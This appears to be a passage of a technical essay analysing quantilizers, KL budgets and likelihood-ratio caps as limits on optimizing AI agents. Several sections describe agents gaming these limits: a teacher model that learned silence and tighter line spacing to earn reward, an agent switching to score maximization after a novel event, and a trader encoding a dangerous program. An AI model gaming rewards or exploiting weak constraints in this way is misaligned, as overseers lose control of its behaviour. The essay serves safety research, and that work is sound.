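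Samples from the reference can reveal a heavy tail but can't rule one out, because the tail may begin only among outputs too rare to appear in the sample.

Researchers can learn more by choosing which outputs to examine than by sampling them from the reference. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can pay experts to label a limited number of outputs and then use the labels to correct an automated judge. In their simplified model, the judge rates good outputs correctly but overrates some bad ones that the reference rarely produces. Suppose there are 1,000 of these bad outputs, and the reference produces one of them once in a million samples on average. By their theorem, even if experts labelled 1.8 billion samples from the reference, at least a dozen bad outputs would remain uncorrected, with 95 percent confidence. A strongly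 optimizing agent would move to those outputs.

Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, starts with a model trained against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to outputs it rarely produces. About 20,000 labels from this distribution would correct all 1,000 errors with the same confidence. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it with samples from the original model did not.

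This is the right place to look for hidden costs, because an optimizing agent would favour these outputs. But the method's guarantee assumes that the judge's errors lie within a fixed range, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually can't verify this. The method also requires an expert who can recognize the harm, as a doctor can recognize a dangerous mistake in a clinical note. That is harder in trading, because nobody can safely test which trades would cause a crash by making them.

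A designer who can't get such evidence has a reason to use a cap, since it requires knowing only the reference's average cost. Even that average is hard to estimate under a power law. In the example above, reducing the typical error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many samples, rather than the 100 times needed when the variance is finite. If the probability of a cost above x fell only as 1/x, the reference's average cost would be infinite, so the cap wouldn't limit the agent's average cost either.

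## Whether the limit holds over many steps

A real trader places orders all month, and many orders together may cause a crash. A limit that is strict for each order can be very loose over the month.

### How each measure accumulates

Suppose the trader makes its monthly choice twelve times and the months are independent. The likelihood ratio for the year is the product of the monthly ratios. Reverse KL averages the logarithm of this product, so the yearly reverse KL is the sum of the monthly values. Chi-squared plus 1 equals E_ρ[t²], and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. The yearly value of chi-squared plus 1 is therefore the product of the monthly values. The table uses the trader's earlier policy of 45, 45 and 10 percent.

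| Measure | Over independent steps | One month | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Adds | 0.643 | 7.71 |
| Forward KL | Adds | 0.456 | 5.47 |
| 1 + chi-squared | Multiplies | 3.475 | About 3.1 million |
| Largest ratio | Multiplies | 10 | 10¹² |
| Total variation | Rises towards 1 | 0.450 | At most 0.9992 |

The contrast between adding and multiplying is partly a matter of scale, because the logarithms of the values in the third and fourth rows also add. But a designer who sees only a small limit at each step can easily miss how fast the product grows. A cap of 2 at each of 20 steps permits a ratio of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, over the whole run, which is enough to make a course of action certain even if it had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy. Keeping the whole-run ratio below 100 with equal caps would require a cap of about 1.26 at each of 20 steps, or about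 1.0046 at each of 1,000.

Real steps are rarely independent. In general, the reverse KL of a whole run is the sum of the step divergences, averaged over the agent's own runs (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same rule for forward KL, but with the average taken over the reference's runs. They also point out that a situation that occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1 nat adds only p nats to the total. The KL for the whole run can therefore be small even if the agent departs far from the reference in a rare situation. If the chi-squared divergence is at most B at every step, whatever has happened before, then it is at most (1 + B)^T − 1 over a run of T steps.

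A reverse KL penalty gives the same policy whether the designer applies it to each month or to the whole year, as long as the months are independent and the year's profit is the sum of the monthly profits. The best policy for the year is proportional to ρ · exp(total profit/β), which is the monthly policy repeated twelve times. A ratio cap gives different policies in the two cases.

### Two games, played separately or together

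MIRI notes that, by Taylor's analysis, ordinary quantilizers "behave poorly in repeated games". In her example of this problem, the agent plays two games. In each, it names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. The reference policy picks both numbers uniformly at random.

First suppose the agent chooses from the top 12.5 percent in each game separately. Both numbers then lie between 0.875 and 1, so the pair always falls in a square of area 0.125², or 1/64. The reference lands in this square one time in 64. If all the hidden cost comes from pairs in the square, the agent's expected cost is 64 times the reference's.

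Now suppose the agent ranks *pairs* by their total and chooses from the top 12.5 percent. These pairs add up to at least 1.5 and form a triangle of area 0.125. Each is 8 times as likely as under the reference. The triangle contains the whole square, so the agent lands in the square one time in eight, and its expected cost is only 8 times the reference's.

The agent averages a total of 1.875 when it chooses separately, compared with 1.667 when it chooses jointly. To limit the ratio for the pair to 8 while choosing separately, the agent would have to choose from the top 35.4 percent in each game, and its average total would fall to 1.646.

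The extra danger disappears if the hidden cost of a pair is the sum of the two numbers' costs. A cap of 8 in each game then limits each number's cost to 8 times its reference value, so the total is also at most 8 times its reference value. Separate choices then have the same guarantee as the joint choice and a better score.

### The trader that writes a program

Another of Taylor's examples shows how badly the assumption that harms add across steps can fail. Every minute, a trading agent buys or sells one share, and its reference policy does each with probability one half. Another computer adds a 0 to a file for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, then runs the file as a program after a million bits. If the agent's trades encoded the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer would run that AI.

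Each trade is harmless on its own and has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, but for a program that fills the file, the ratio over the whole run is 2^1,000,000, or about 10^301,030. A designer who assumes that harm adds across trades would overlook this and conclude that the agent is at most twice as harmful as the reference.

The example shows that "costs add" is a claim about the world, and that nobody can test it by inspecting trades one at a time. The example is not a prediction about quantilizers, because an agent that judged each trade by its expected profit would have no reason to write the program.

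Harmful patterns can also arise without any planning. In a falling market, selling may score slightly better than buying in every minute. An agent that quantilizes each minute separately with q = 0.5 would then sell every minute, producing the long runs of sales described earlier.

### Capping whole courses of action

The direct remedy is to treat each whole course of action as one choice and sample from the best fraction q of these courses. With a cap of 100, the probability of the million-bit program is at most 100 × 2^−1,000,000.

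For a designer with a good simulator, the number of draws depends on the cap, not on the length of the run. But the agent has to respond to the market, so it must choose a plan that specifies an order for every possible sequence of market moves. With two possible orders and two possible market moves each minute, there are about 10³⁰⁸ plans for ten minutes. The agent can draw plans from the reference instead of listing them all, but it still has to estimate the expected profit of each plan it draws.

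The cap also makes the agent much less useful on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and scores at each step follow a bell curve.

| Constraint | Average gain per step, in standard deviations | Largest ratio over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 at each step | 2.67 | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Cap of 100 on the whole run | 0.27 | 100 |
| Cap of 1.047 at each step | 0.10 | 100 |

A designer who wants to cap the whole run should let the agent choose whole runs, because dividing the allowance equally between steps loses more than half of the gain. Even so, the gain per step under a whole-run cap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

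A likelihood-ratio cap on the whole run makes some long tasks practically impossible. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the reference gets each one right half the time. With a cap of 2 at each step, the agent can finish the project every time. With a cap of 100 on the whole run, its chance of finishing is at most 8 × 10⁻²⁹. A reverse KL budget of 4.605 nats for the whole run would allow a 7 percent chance of success, but it would also allow a 7 percent chance of a disaster that is just as rare under the reference.

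The main argument for limiting each step instead of the whole project is that a chain of moderate choices can take the agent beyond the range of ordinary courses of action, which a task such as curing a disease may require. If each of 100 choices is at the 99th percentile, the reference policy would match the total score only about once in 10¹¹⁹ runs. Moderation at each step may still have some benefit, but the quantilizer's guarantee doesn't apply to the whole project unless the project's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps.

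### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* is a compromise between the two kinds of limit. It assumes that costs add over time but accounts for how each action changes later situations.

The setting is a finite Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions and known probabilities of moving between states. Each state s has a known reward R(s) and an unknown, nonnegative penalty P(s). As before, γ discounts later steps. The designer knows only that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1, and chooses a number η that converts penalties into units of reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average of R − ηP under the worst penalties consistent with that bound.

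The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most often relative to the reference, as in the argument for capping single actions. If μ_π(s) is the share of time that the occupancy measure gives to state s, the guaranteed value is

E_μπ[R] − η · max_s μ_π(s)/μ_ρ(s)

When there is only one step and each action has its own state, this is the quantilizer's guarantee of E_π[U] − k/q, with η in place of k.

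Over many steps the agent can't choose the shares of time freely, because some policy must be able to produce them. *computing an exact quantilal policy* finds the best policy with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the guaranteed value V and φ(s, a), the share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. The algorithm works as follows:

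1. Require every φ(s, a) to be at least zero and all of them to sum to 1.
2. Require the time spent in each state to equal what the starting distribution ζ and the moves from other states supply: Σ_a φ(s, a) = (1 − γ)ζ(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} Pr(s given s′, a′) · φ(s′, a′).
3. Set φ to zero in every state that the reference never visits.
4. For every other state s, require V to be at most E[R] − η · Σ_a φ(s, a)/μ_ρ(s).
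5. Maximize V, then take each action in state s with probability proportional to φ(s, a).

The running time is polynomial in the size of the model, and the resulting policy depends only on the current state. Suppose the trader's state records the number of consecutive sales, up to ten. The reference spends about 1/1,024 of its time at ten. If the solution's largest ratio is 100, the agent spends at most about 10 percent of its time there, whereas a cap of 2 on each order would let it stay there almost permanently.

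This method doesn't work for the program-writing trader. The state would have to record the whole file to represent the harm, and the file has 2^1,000,000 possible contents, so even an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is impractical. The method also requires the designer to know how the environment behaves and how often the reference visits each state.

### Limits per token and per response

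For a language model, a step is one token (a word or part of a word) and a run is a whole response. Zhang and Ba show that applying a reverse KL penalty to single tokens penalizes each token only for its own departure from the reference policy, while applying it to the whole response also penalizes each token for all later departures. Yao and colleagues' corrected penalty also counts these later departures.

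A penalty on each token doesn't always compound. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* describes a token-level method that scores each token by how much it changes the response's expected reward. Over a whole response, these scores add up to the final reward minus the reward expected at the start. If rewards have a range of R, the new model's probability of a response is therefore at most exp(R/β) times that of the model that produced the training data, which is the same cap that a whole-response penalty implies. This cap applies to one round of training, and further rounds from the new model multiply it.

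A fixed threshold on each token gives a weaker limit, because the total KL it allows grows with the number of tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses a hybrid that samples from one model where its next-token distribution is within ε of a second model's, and from the second model elsewhere. The hybrid's KL from the second model over the whole response is at most ε times the average number of tokens that come from the first. With ε = 0.01 nats and 1,000 such tokens, the bound is 10 nats, and a reverse KL of that size is enough to raise an event's probability from one in a million to 76 percent.

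Whole-response limits have a different problem because they also count changes in wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL between complete outputs into the KL between the actions they represent and the average KL between wordings of the same action. If rewards and consequences depend only on the action, the best policy keeps the reference's wording for each action and changes only how often it chooses each one. A trained model may change its wording anyway, so a designer who cares about actions should measure the divergence between the action distributions.

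Most recent experiments on this question concern stable training and measure distance from the recent version of the model that generated the training data, not from a trusted reference. Li and colleagues consider a 4,096-token response with a divergence of at most 10⁻⁴ nats at each token. The classical bound on the error in the training objective is then 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with further assumptions, which is still more than the maximum reward. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives bounds that depend on response length.

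Li and colleagues propose leaving a whole response out of training if any token exceeds the limit. This excludes long responses more often, since they contain more tokens that might exceed it.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the total variation at each token, and tightens that limit if earlier tokens have drifted too far on average. In one of its settings the limit is 0.15 and the allowed average is 0.015. If we ignore a further adjustment for a token's position, nine tokens that each diverge by 0.03 reduce the limit for the tenth to 0.015. When a token exceeds its limit, the method ignores any training signal that would push it further from the earlier model.

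The methods were tested on four versions of the Qwen3 language model. The table gives the best average accuracy, in percent, on three years of a mathematics competition.

| What the limit applies to | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | 28.19 | 10.90 | 28.89 | 49.23 |
| The worst token in a response | 25.21 | 9.72 | 26.73 | 20.27 |
| The average over a response | 26.87 | 11.70 | 27.98 | 48.96 |
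| Running budget | 31.88 | 12.78 | 31.11 | 54.79 |

The running budget did best on every model, but Mao and colleagues were testing their own method, and they picked each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they scored it on. Performance fell when they shuffled the position-dependent limits within a response, which suggests that strictness matters most early in a response. The budget wouldn't work as a safety limit because it grows with every token. After 1,000 tokens the permitted total is about 15, while a total variation of 1 already means that two distributions don't overlap at all.

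### The facts about costs that matter

Whether to limit each step or the whole run depends on how the harm arises. If each step's harm depends only on that step, and actions don't change later situations, a limit on each step is enough. A limit on the whole run would then make the agent less useful without improving the guarantee on expected harm.

If actions change later situations, and the total harm is the sum of the harms in situations the designer can list, the limit should apply to the time spent in each situation, as in quantilal control. If the harm depends on a pattern that the list doesn't capture, only a cap on whole courses of action keeps the guarantee.

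How long a harmful pattern takes to build up also matters. If a crash can result only from orders placed within ten minutes of each other, and the market then recovers fully, the designer can cap the ratio over every ten-minute period instead of the whole month. A cap of 100 over ten orders allows a ratio of 1.58 on each order, far more than the same cap would allow if it covered the whole month.

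Records of the reference's behaviour can show whether the cost of a common pattern equals the sum of the costs of its steps. For example, a designer could compare the effect of ten sales in a row with ten times the effect of one. The reference makes ten sales in a row about once in 1,000 ten-minute periods, so a few months of trading should contain several such runs. It makes 40 in a row only about once in a trillion 40-minute periods, so for longer patterns the designer has to rely on an understanding of how the market works.

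## Whether the reference makes the dangerous action rare

The earlier sections calculate each limit from δ, the probability that the reference policy produces a harmful event, and assume that δ is known. In practice the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it may be much more likely to produce the event than people are. The table shows the agent's maximum probability of producing the event for different values of δ, with budgets matched to the 1% quantilizer.

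| Constraint | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻⁴ | δ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Chi-squared, 99 | 1.0% | 10% | 100% |
| Reverse KL, 4.605 nats | 38% | 57% | 100% |

Suppose people cause the event once in a million decisions, but the model gives it a probability of one in a hundred. All three constraints then let the agent cause it every time, which supports the claim that the reference matters more than the divergence. But if the model correctly gives the event a probability of one in a million, the cap's limit is about 3,800 times lower than reverse KL's. The cap's limit is proportional to δ, so the accuracy of the reference matters most for a cap.

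### What imitation training guarantees

Let τ be the *trusted policy*, meaning how people behave, and let ρ be the model that imitates them. Training ρ to predict people's actions makes KL(τ‖ρ) small. The designer then keeps KL(π‖ρ) small, where π is the agent's policy, and hopes that this also keeps the agent close to the people, making KL(π‖τ) small.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that an agent's policy π can be close to a model ρ of people's policy τ, and the model close to the people, without the agent being close to the people. In its example with two actions, the people never take the dangerous action, the model takes it 0.5 percent of the time, and the agent copies the model exactly. KL(τ‖ρ) is then about 0.005 nats and KL(π‖ρ) is zero, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the people never do. A similar example exists for any limit above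 zero on the first two divergences.

Likelihood-ratio caps do combine as the designer hopes. If the model never takes an action more than K times as often as the people it imitates, and the agent never takes it more than 1/q times as often as the model, then the agent takes it at most K/q times as often as the people. But imitation training doesn't guarantee that any such K exists. Giving probability ε to an action that people never take adds only −log(1 − ε), or about ε, to the average training loss. With ε = 1/10,000, developers would hardly notice the added loss, but a cap of 1/q = 100 would let the agent take the action 1 percent of the time.

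A model can also reasonably overestimate the chance of a rare action. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives 1/(n + 2) after n observations without it. After 10,000 months of trading data without an order flood, a model using this rule would estimate the chance of a flood the next month at about 1 in 10,000. Lowering the estimate to 1 in a million would take about a million such months.

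An imitator that samples from its own predictions will rarely act on such an estimate. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. An agent that maximizes a score is more dangerous because it can search for high-scoring actions that the imitator has failed to rule out.

### A cheap switch in a new situation

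The main theorem of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* shows how cheaply an agent can exploit this. It concerns an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the people's actions. A program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule. The proof works as follows:

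1. Choose an event E that has never happened before, such as a share index passing a certain round number.
2. For every program that might describe the people, there is a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to a policy with a nearly maximal score.
3. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute the score and search for the policy. If this takes Δ bits, the twin's prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
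4. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so no amount of earlier data can change their relative weights.
5. When E happens, the twins together therefore have at least about 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator gives every course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it.

An agent that switches to this policy after E has a reverse KL of at most Δ · log 2, or 0.69Δ nats. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.) This bound covers the total KL, so it stays the same however long the agent goes on maximizing its score. The agent can also keep its KL budget for after E by imitating people until then.

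The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data only means that more of the simple events have already happened, so the simplest new one takes longer to describe. The paper proves that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that reaching a particular time step is itself a new event, and even a very large number, such as 10¹⁰⁰, can have a short description.

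If we treat the switch as the harmful event, the theorem implies that δ is at least 2^−Δ. The next table applies the earlier formulas to this value. Its third and fourth columns give the probability of switching that each constraint is certain to allow when it covers the whole run after E.

| Extra code, Δ | Reverse KL needed to switch every time | Probability allowed by 4.605 nats | Probability allowed by a cap of 100 |
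|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 13.9 nats | 38% | 0.01% |
| 50 bits | 34.7 nats | 14% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 bits | 69.3 nats | 7% | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |

The theorem applies to a cap too. Step 5 holds for every course of action, so a cap of 2^Δ would let the agent switch every time. But a cap of 100 corresponds to only 6.6 bits, and code that describes an event, a score and a search procedure is probably much longer than that.

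The theorem relies on Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run, and real language models may not favour short programs in the same way. The theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget, so an agent must still be capable enough to find it. That policy is dangerous only if nearly maximal scores require harmful behaviour, which the paper assumes.

### The silent teacher

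The researchers therefore tested a real language model in the simulated teacher-student experiment described earlier. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and was also the reference for the teacher. Conversations lasted 256 tokens. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral in tone, which earned the teacher half a point.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its first few empty turns used much of the budget, but Mixtral then predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used almost no more of it. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which left room for more student replies and therefore more reward. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly all 10 moving towards silence, with moderate success.

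The researchers then had GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 to 84.7 | 29.0 to 71.0 |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 to 88.7 | 4.0 to 96.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 to 82.3 | 14.3 to 85.7 |

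The researchers also trained the teachers further on 512-token conversations with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL available per token. Empty turns were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although less KL per token might be expected to make the teachers behave more like Mixtral. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, so the researchers advise developers to track total KL instead of KL per token.

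An agent that always follows some pattern can stay within 10 nats of the reference only if the reference produces that pattern in at least one in about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations. The researchers find it implausible that even this small a share of real teachers would keep saying nothing to a student, so they infer that the agent was more than 10 nats away from real behaviour and argue that the reference was at fault.

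This inference is reasonable for an agent that is silent in every conversation, but the teacher with 10 nats was only partly successful. An agent that follows the pattern in half of its conversations can stay within 10 nats even if the reference produces it in only about one in two billion conversations. Nobody measured how often teachers in the training data fall silent. The experiment was also small. The researchers did seven training runs and discarded one because the agent earned too little reward. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can use a modest budget to push a language model into a simple repetitive pattern that the model then continues by itself.

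### What a ratio cap would have done

Budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to caps of about 22,000 and 485 million, respectively, so a cap of 100 on the whole conversation would have been far stricter. If Mixtral produces the silent pattern once in 22,000 conversations, the capped teacher could produce it in at most 0.45 percent of conversations. But if real teachers produce it only once in 100 million conversations, the capped teacher could still produce it about 450,000 times as often. A cap of 100 on each token would give much less protection, because the per-token ratios multiply over the conversation.

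A designer can measure the model's own harm instead of relying on its resemblance to people. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose a cap. The method runs a safe reference policy, records how often that policy breaks a rule, and weights each observation by the likelihood ratio to estimate how often a less cautious policy would break the rule. It then finds a cap that keeps the new policy's risk within a level the designer sets. In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate caps sometimes improved performance too, because the agent wasted fewer attempts on designs that couldn't be made.

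This method requires harm that someone can observe, such as a false statement in a medical answer. It also needs a lot of data when the harm is rare. If n runs of the reference produce no harm, its true rate of harm could be as high as about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. Under a cap of 100, the agent's rate could then be as high as 300/n, so showing that it is below 0.01 percent would take about three million harmless runs of the reference.

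### An imitator that underestimates

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes replacing the usual imitator with a pessimistic one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. This imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by how probable they are given the data. It keeps each model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

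Suppose three models of ordinary traders are still plausible:

| | Hold the index fund | Trade on price movements | Flood the exchange | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Model B | 85% | 15% | 0 | |
| Model C | 92% | 7.9% | 0.1% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 85% | 7.9% | 0 | 7.1% |

An imitator that averaged the three models equally would flood the exchange 0.37 percent of the time, and a cap of 100 would let an agent raise this to 37 percent. The pessimistic imitator never floods the exchange unless it asks the demonstrator and the demonstrator chooses to flood it.

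As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Using these lower probabilities in place of the demonstrator's can only increase reverse KL, so an agent that stays within a KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. Likewise, if a ratio cap keeps π(a) to at most 1/q times the imitator's probability, π(a) is also at most τ(a)/q. An action that the demonstrator never takes now has a reference probability of zero, which solves the problem of the two-outcome example.

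The true model remains among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁹, this is 99.9 percent. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but the imitator also asks for help more often because it keeps more models, which disagree more often. There may also be no policy that fits the agent's budget, in which case the agent has to ask for help or decline to act.

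Cohen and colleagues prove that the sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite, so asking becomes rarer over time, but the imitator may never stop asking. If the probability fell as 1/√t, for example, the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. In a toy example, an imitator with about half a million possible models learned to recommend restaurants for a travel agent's three clients. It asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Assuming equal prior weights, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be much help in predicting how often the imitator will ask in practice.

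A similar weakness affects their theorem that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely when the imitator acts alone. With the same numbers, the theorem gives no useful limit unless the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The guarantee for an agent constrained to the imitator doesn't depend on these enormous constants, so it is more useful to a designer.

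One larger obstacle is that the true demonstrator must be among the imitator's candidate models, a condition that Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. Another is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for a large model, so *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* contains no experiment with it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a first step, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may leave out a plausible model that gives the dangerous action a low probability.

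### Later attempts

Consensus sampling, introduced earlier as a way to draw from several models, is a practical method similar to the pessimistic imitator. The designer chooses how many models, s, to rely on. The method accepts a candidate output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. With s = 1, it samples in proportion to the lowest probability, like the pessimistic imitator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* proves that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, where R is the maximum number of rounds the method runs before returning no output.

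In one test, one of three image generators hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a generator at random would produce such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced no such pictures for 30 prompts. It refused to answer 37 percent of the prompts with one round, but answered all of them with four. Long texts are harder, because even harmless language models may give the same text very different probabilities, and the method then refuses. It also can't correct a mistake that all the models share. If several language models all predict that a silent teacher will stay silent, their predictions will agree on the pattern that the agent exploited. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by detecting and excluding models that seem unsafe for a particular task, but this wouldn't help with a shared mistake.

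*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can make errors they cannot undo. The agent asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations, which lets it learn safely without trying every action. But it must still decide which situations are similar, and two market conditions may look alike to the agent yet differ in a way that makes a trade dangerous.

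*Golden Handcuffs Make Safer AI Agents* comes closer to solving the problem raised by the theorem about new events. Its agent learns to expect high rewards, which makes it avoid unfamiliar situations where rewards might be low, and it sometimes hands control to a mentor. The paper proves that the agent's own optimizing never triggers an event with a short description before a mentor has triggered it. The proof doesn't cover harms that take a long description, or events a mentor has already triggered.

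*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead assumes that the reference is a cautious policy that meets the safety requirement under every plausible model of the environment. The reference then doesn't need to resemble human behavior, but the designer has to know what the safety requirement is.

### Ordinary actions with large consequences

Even a perfect imitation of people may be a poor reference. Taylor worries that most ordinary actions could be either very good or very bad, because small events can have large and distant effects. The good and bad effects might cancel out on average, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. A quantilizer could then keep most of the harm without the benefits.

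Suppose that half of all ordinary trades eventually harm other people by a million units each and the other half benefit them by the same amount. The average effect is zero, but the average hidden harm, not counting the benefits, is 500,000. If the harmful trades score slightly better, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes only those, and the average hidden harm rises to a million. The quantilizer's largest likelihood ratio is only 2 and its reverse KL only 0.69 nats. The cap's guarantee still holds, since a million is exactly twice 500,000, but that bound is useless when the reference's hidden harm is so large.

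The agent does this damage only if the score is related to the distant effects, because otherwise the good and bad effects still cancel out on average. But even a weak relation could matter. If 51 percent of the trades it chooses are harmful, the average net harm is 20,000 per trade. There is little reason to expect such a relation when the score is one month's profit. It becomes more likely if the score covers many years and the agent can predict effects that people can't.

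Taylor leaves open how serious this problem is in practice. A stricter cap is a poor solution, because an agent can cause the harm just by choosing the higher-scoring half of ordinary actions, and an agent that can't do even that is hardly better than the reference. The designer would do better to choose a reference whose actions have small effects, both good and bad, or a score that doesn't depend on distant consequences.
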